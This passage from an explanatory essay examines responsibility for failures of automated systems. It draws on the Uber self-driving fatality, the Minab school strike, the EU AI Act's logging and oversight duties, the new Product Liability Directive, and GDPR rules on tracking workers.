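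Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the exact outcome. Suppose a company deploys an agent that makes 20 decisions a week and gets 5% of them wrong. The company can't know which decisions will be wrong, but it should expect about 50 errors a year, and it chose to accept them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable level of failure. People are then responsible for setting that level sensibly, building the machine to meet it, and using it properly. If they all do this, a rare death may be nobody's fault, like a death in the collapse of a well-designed bridge.

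The disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. Sparrow is mainly concerned with blame, and accepting a small risk of a massacre is less blameworthy than ordering one. But a person or company that isn't to blame can still have a duty to explain what happened, correct the problem and compensate the victims. The argument for a responsibility gap is much weaker for these duties, because the law can assign them in advance.

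The pump shutdown leaves no responsibility gap, even for blame, because each failure came from someone's choice. A stronger example of a gap would be an agent that passed thorough tests and then behaved in a completely new way. Agents that save lessons from earlier work, like the one that triages Kiro's alarms, are closer to Matthias's learning machines than a model that stays the same between updates. But if the log includes each saved lesson, an investigator can at least trace how the agent's behaviour changed.

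### The moral crumple zone

Another danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

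In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, which is a form of supervision with a veto. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to prevent its drivers from becoming complacent. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

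The case partly fits Elish's account. The driver had some control, since she could probably have stopped in time if she had been watching. But her inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber had given her, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

The earlier list of what supervisors need is a fair test of how much blame they deserve. The pump supervisor had notice and authority, but the screen left out the most important information. Some criticism would be fair if the supervisor could have opened a temperature chart with one click and had been trained to do so. But if the plant only disciplined the supervisor, the next one would see the same misleading screen.

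### Who had to verify the target at Minab

The law of war also divides responsibility. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on all countries.

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated label, but according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the targeting officers at Central Command, the military lawyers and the approving commander also had a duty to verify it. The article adds that a legal review based on the old label would not have revealed the mistake.

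The agency's leaders may share responsibility. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years. He said that analysts had repeatedly warned about overdue reviews, but that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If this is true, the person who failed to update one entry was working under leaders who tolerated such failures.

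Iran also had duties, because governments must take precautions to protect civilians under their control. Boothby considers it a clear breach of the law to put a school so close to a military compound, but a breach by Iran wouldn't remove the attacker's duty to verify the target.

### Whether the strike was a crime

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. Just Security finds that US forces likely violated that law in two ways at Minab, by attacking a civilian building and by failing to do everything feasible to check it. The US position is more lenient about the attack itself because it allows for a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

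Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so a strike based on an old database entry would fall well short of that standard. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross does too. The US military generally requires a deliberate act.

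In September, a UN fact-finding mission took the broader view, finding that the US had "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Earlier accounts mentioned only the outdated label.

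The finding isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The strongest evidence of recklessness would be proof that someone involved in the strike knew the entry might be wrong and went ahead anyway. The 2019 note doesn't prove this, because it never reached the commanders.

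Just Security considers dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would need to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. But Article 92 applies only to people subject to military law, which would normally exclude civilian analysts and software contractors. Dereliction would also be easier to prove against an officer with one specific task than against leaders who had cut the staff for checking targets. A prosecution could therefore create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

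The government's own responsibility doesn't depend on convicting anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* notes that a state that violates the laws of war must provide full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate its own forces and prosecute them where appropriate.

### What difference the software makes

None of these legal analyses treats software as an excuse. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use AI to choose targets must verify both the target and the reliability of the AI system. A person's final decision isn't enough if that person depends on information from a system nobody has properly tested.

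Bo writes that targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if Maven did use outdated data at Minab, failing to set these options correctly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. The integrator in the pump example made the same kind of mistake by removing the limit on data age.

Software can also make verification harder. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If checking each one takes half an hour, as in the earlier example, 500 people would have to be checking targets at once. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that armed forces will instead treat the faster pace as normal and lower their idea of what checks are "feasible". They also expect tracing who knew what to become harder, though they don't think this removes anyone's legal responsibility.

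Minab is therefore weak evidence for the gap Sparrow describes. If Maven recommended the school, it was repeating a label people had given the building, and several people had a duty to check that label. The more serious problem is that each of them may have known too little to be guilty of a crime. This problem is older than AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map.

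### The EU AI Act

Under Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, "high-risk" AI systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that human supervisors can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Companies that use the systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

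These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with amendments that took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Deadlines for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules move to 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

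Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives as examples monitoring water pressure and controlling fire alarms in cloud-computing centres. An agent that protects a waterworks from dangerous pressure would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that reorders pallets would not. The introduction also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, such as an agent that only isolates infected servers.

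A log can comply with the Act and still be inadequate for an investigation. Article 12 sets general aims for logging, such as helping to identify risks, but its detailed list of what to record applies only to certain biometric systems. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a plant to record what the supervisor saw or for how long. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because people may discover a fault or bring a claim years later.

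The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A targeting system like Maven would therefore be exempt, even if a European army used it. The law of war and national military rules would still apply.

### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software and covers compensation for harm to people, not companies, according to the European Parliament's summary. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update changes them substantially, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). An agent that is updated often could therefore come under the new rules without anyone buying a new product.

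Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Defects and causation can still be hard to prove for complicated software. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence in court, and EUbusiness reports that the rules ease the burden of proof when a case is too complex for the victim. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a good decision log could help either side.

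According to the law firm Reed Smith, missing security updates can count as a defect, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. But the directive wouldn't help the chemical plant recover its $40,000, because it doesn't cover companies' losses or property used only for professional purposes. The plant would have to rely on its contracts or national law. If the same defect had instead caused the agent to restart a pump and injure a technician, the technician could bring a claim against the manufacturer.

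Under the directive, a company that uses a product generally isn't liable for its defects unless the company has substantially modified it. Claims against a careless operator depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Injured people must generally claim within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and the responsible company, and usually within ten years of the product going on sale. The alarm records described earlier would take up 15 gigabytes a year, or about 150 gigabytes over ten years, so there is little practical reason to delete them after six months.

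### Workers in the tracking data

Tracking equipment usually also tracks the people who move it. A forklift's position records, combined with a list of shifts, show where each driver was, when they took breaks and how fast they worked. This makes the records personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the company only wanted to know where its forklifts were.

Workers then have the right to know what the company collects and why, to see their own data, and in many cases to object. The company needs a lawful reason for the tracking, and consent is often a weak one because employees may not feel free to refuse. It must collect no more than it needs and must not use the data for an incompatible purpose. The law also protects workers against significant decisions made entirely by software, such as an automatic dismissal. The United States has no general federal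 equivalent, so workers' rights there depend more on state law and union agreements.

In December 2023, France's data-protection authority fined Amazon €32 million under these rules for how it monitored workers in its French warehouses. The handheld scanners that tracked parcels also recorded when workers had been idle for ten minutes or more, and when they scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The authority accepted that Amazon needed some of this data to run the warehouses, but objected to keeping detailed records of every worker for 31 days. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed.

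In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by four votes to three, against a Portuguese medical sales representative whose employer had dismissed him using data from a tracker in his company car. He had known about the tracker, and the Portuguese court had relied only on the distances he drove, which intruded less on his privacy than a record of everywhere he went.

Companies can often monitor equipment with much less data than they could collect. Recording a forklift's position every second produces 28,800 positions in an eight-hour shift, but planning its maintenance may require only its running hours and the number of hard impacts. If the company uses the same data to evaluate drivers, the software may also fall within the AI Act's high-risk category for monitoring workers' performance. From December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using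 such a system.

The decision log also monitors the supervisor, since it records details such as the approval of a request after 11 seconds. Investigators need this information after an accident, but a manager could use it to rank staff by speed, which would encourage the hurried approvals that the log is meant to expose. The company can reduce this risk by limiting access to named investigators, recording each time someone opens the log, and agreeing with workers in advance on how it may use the data.
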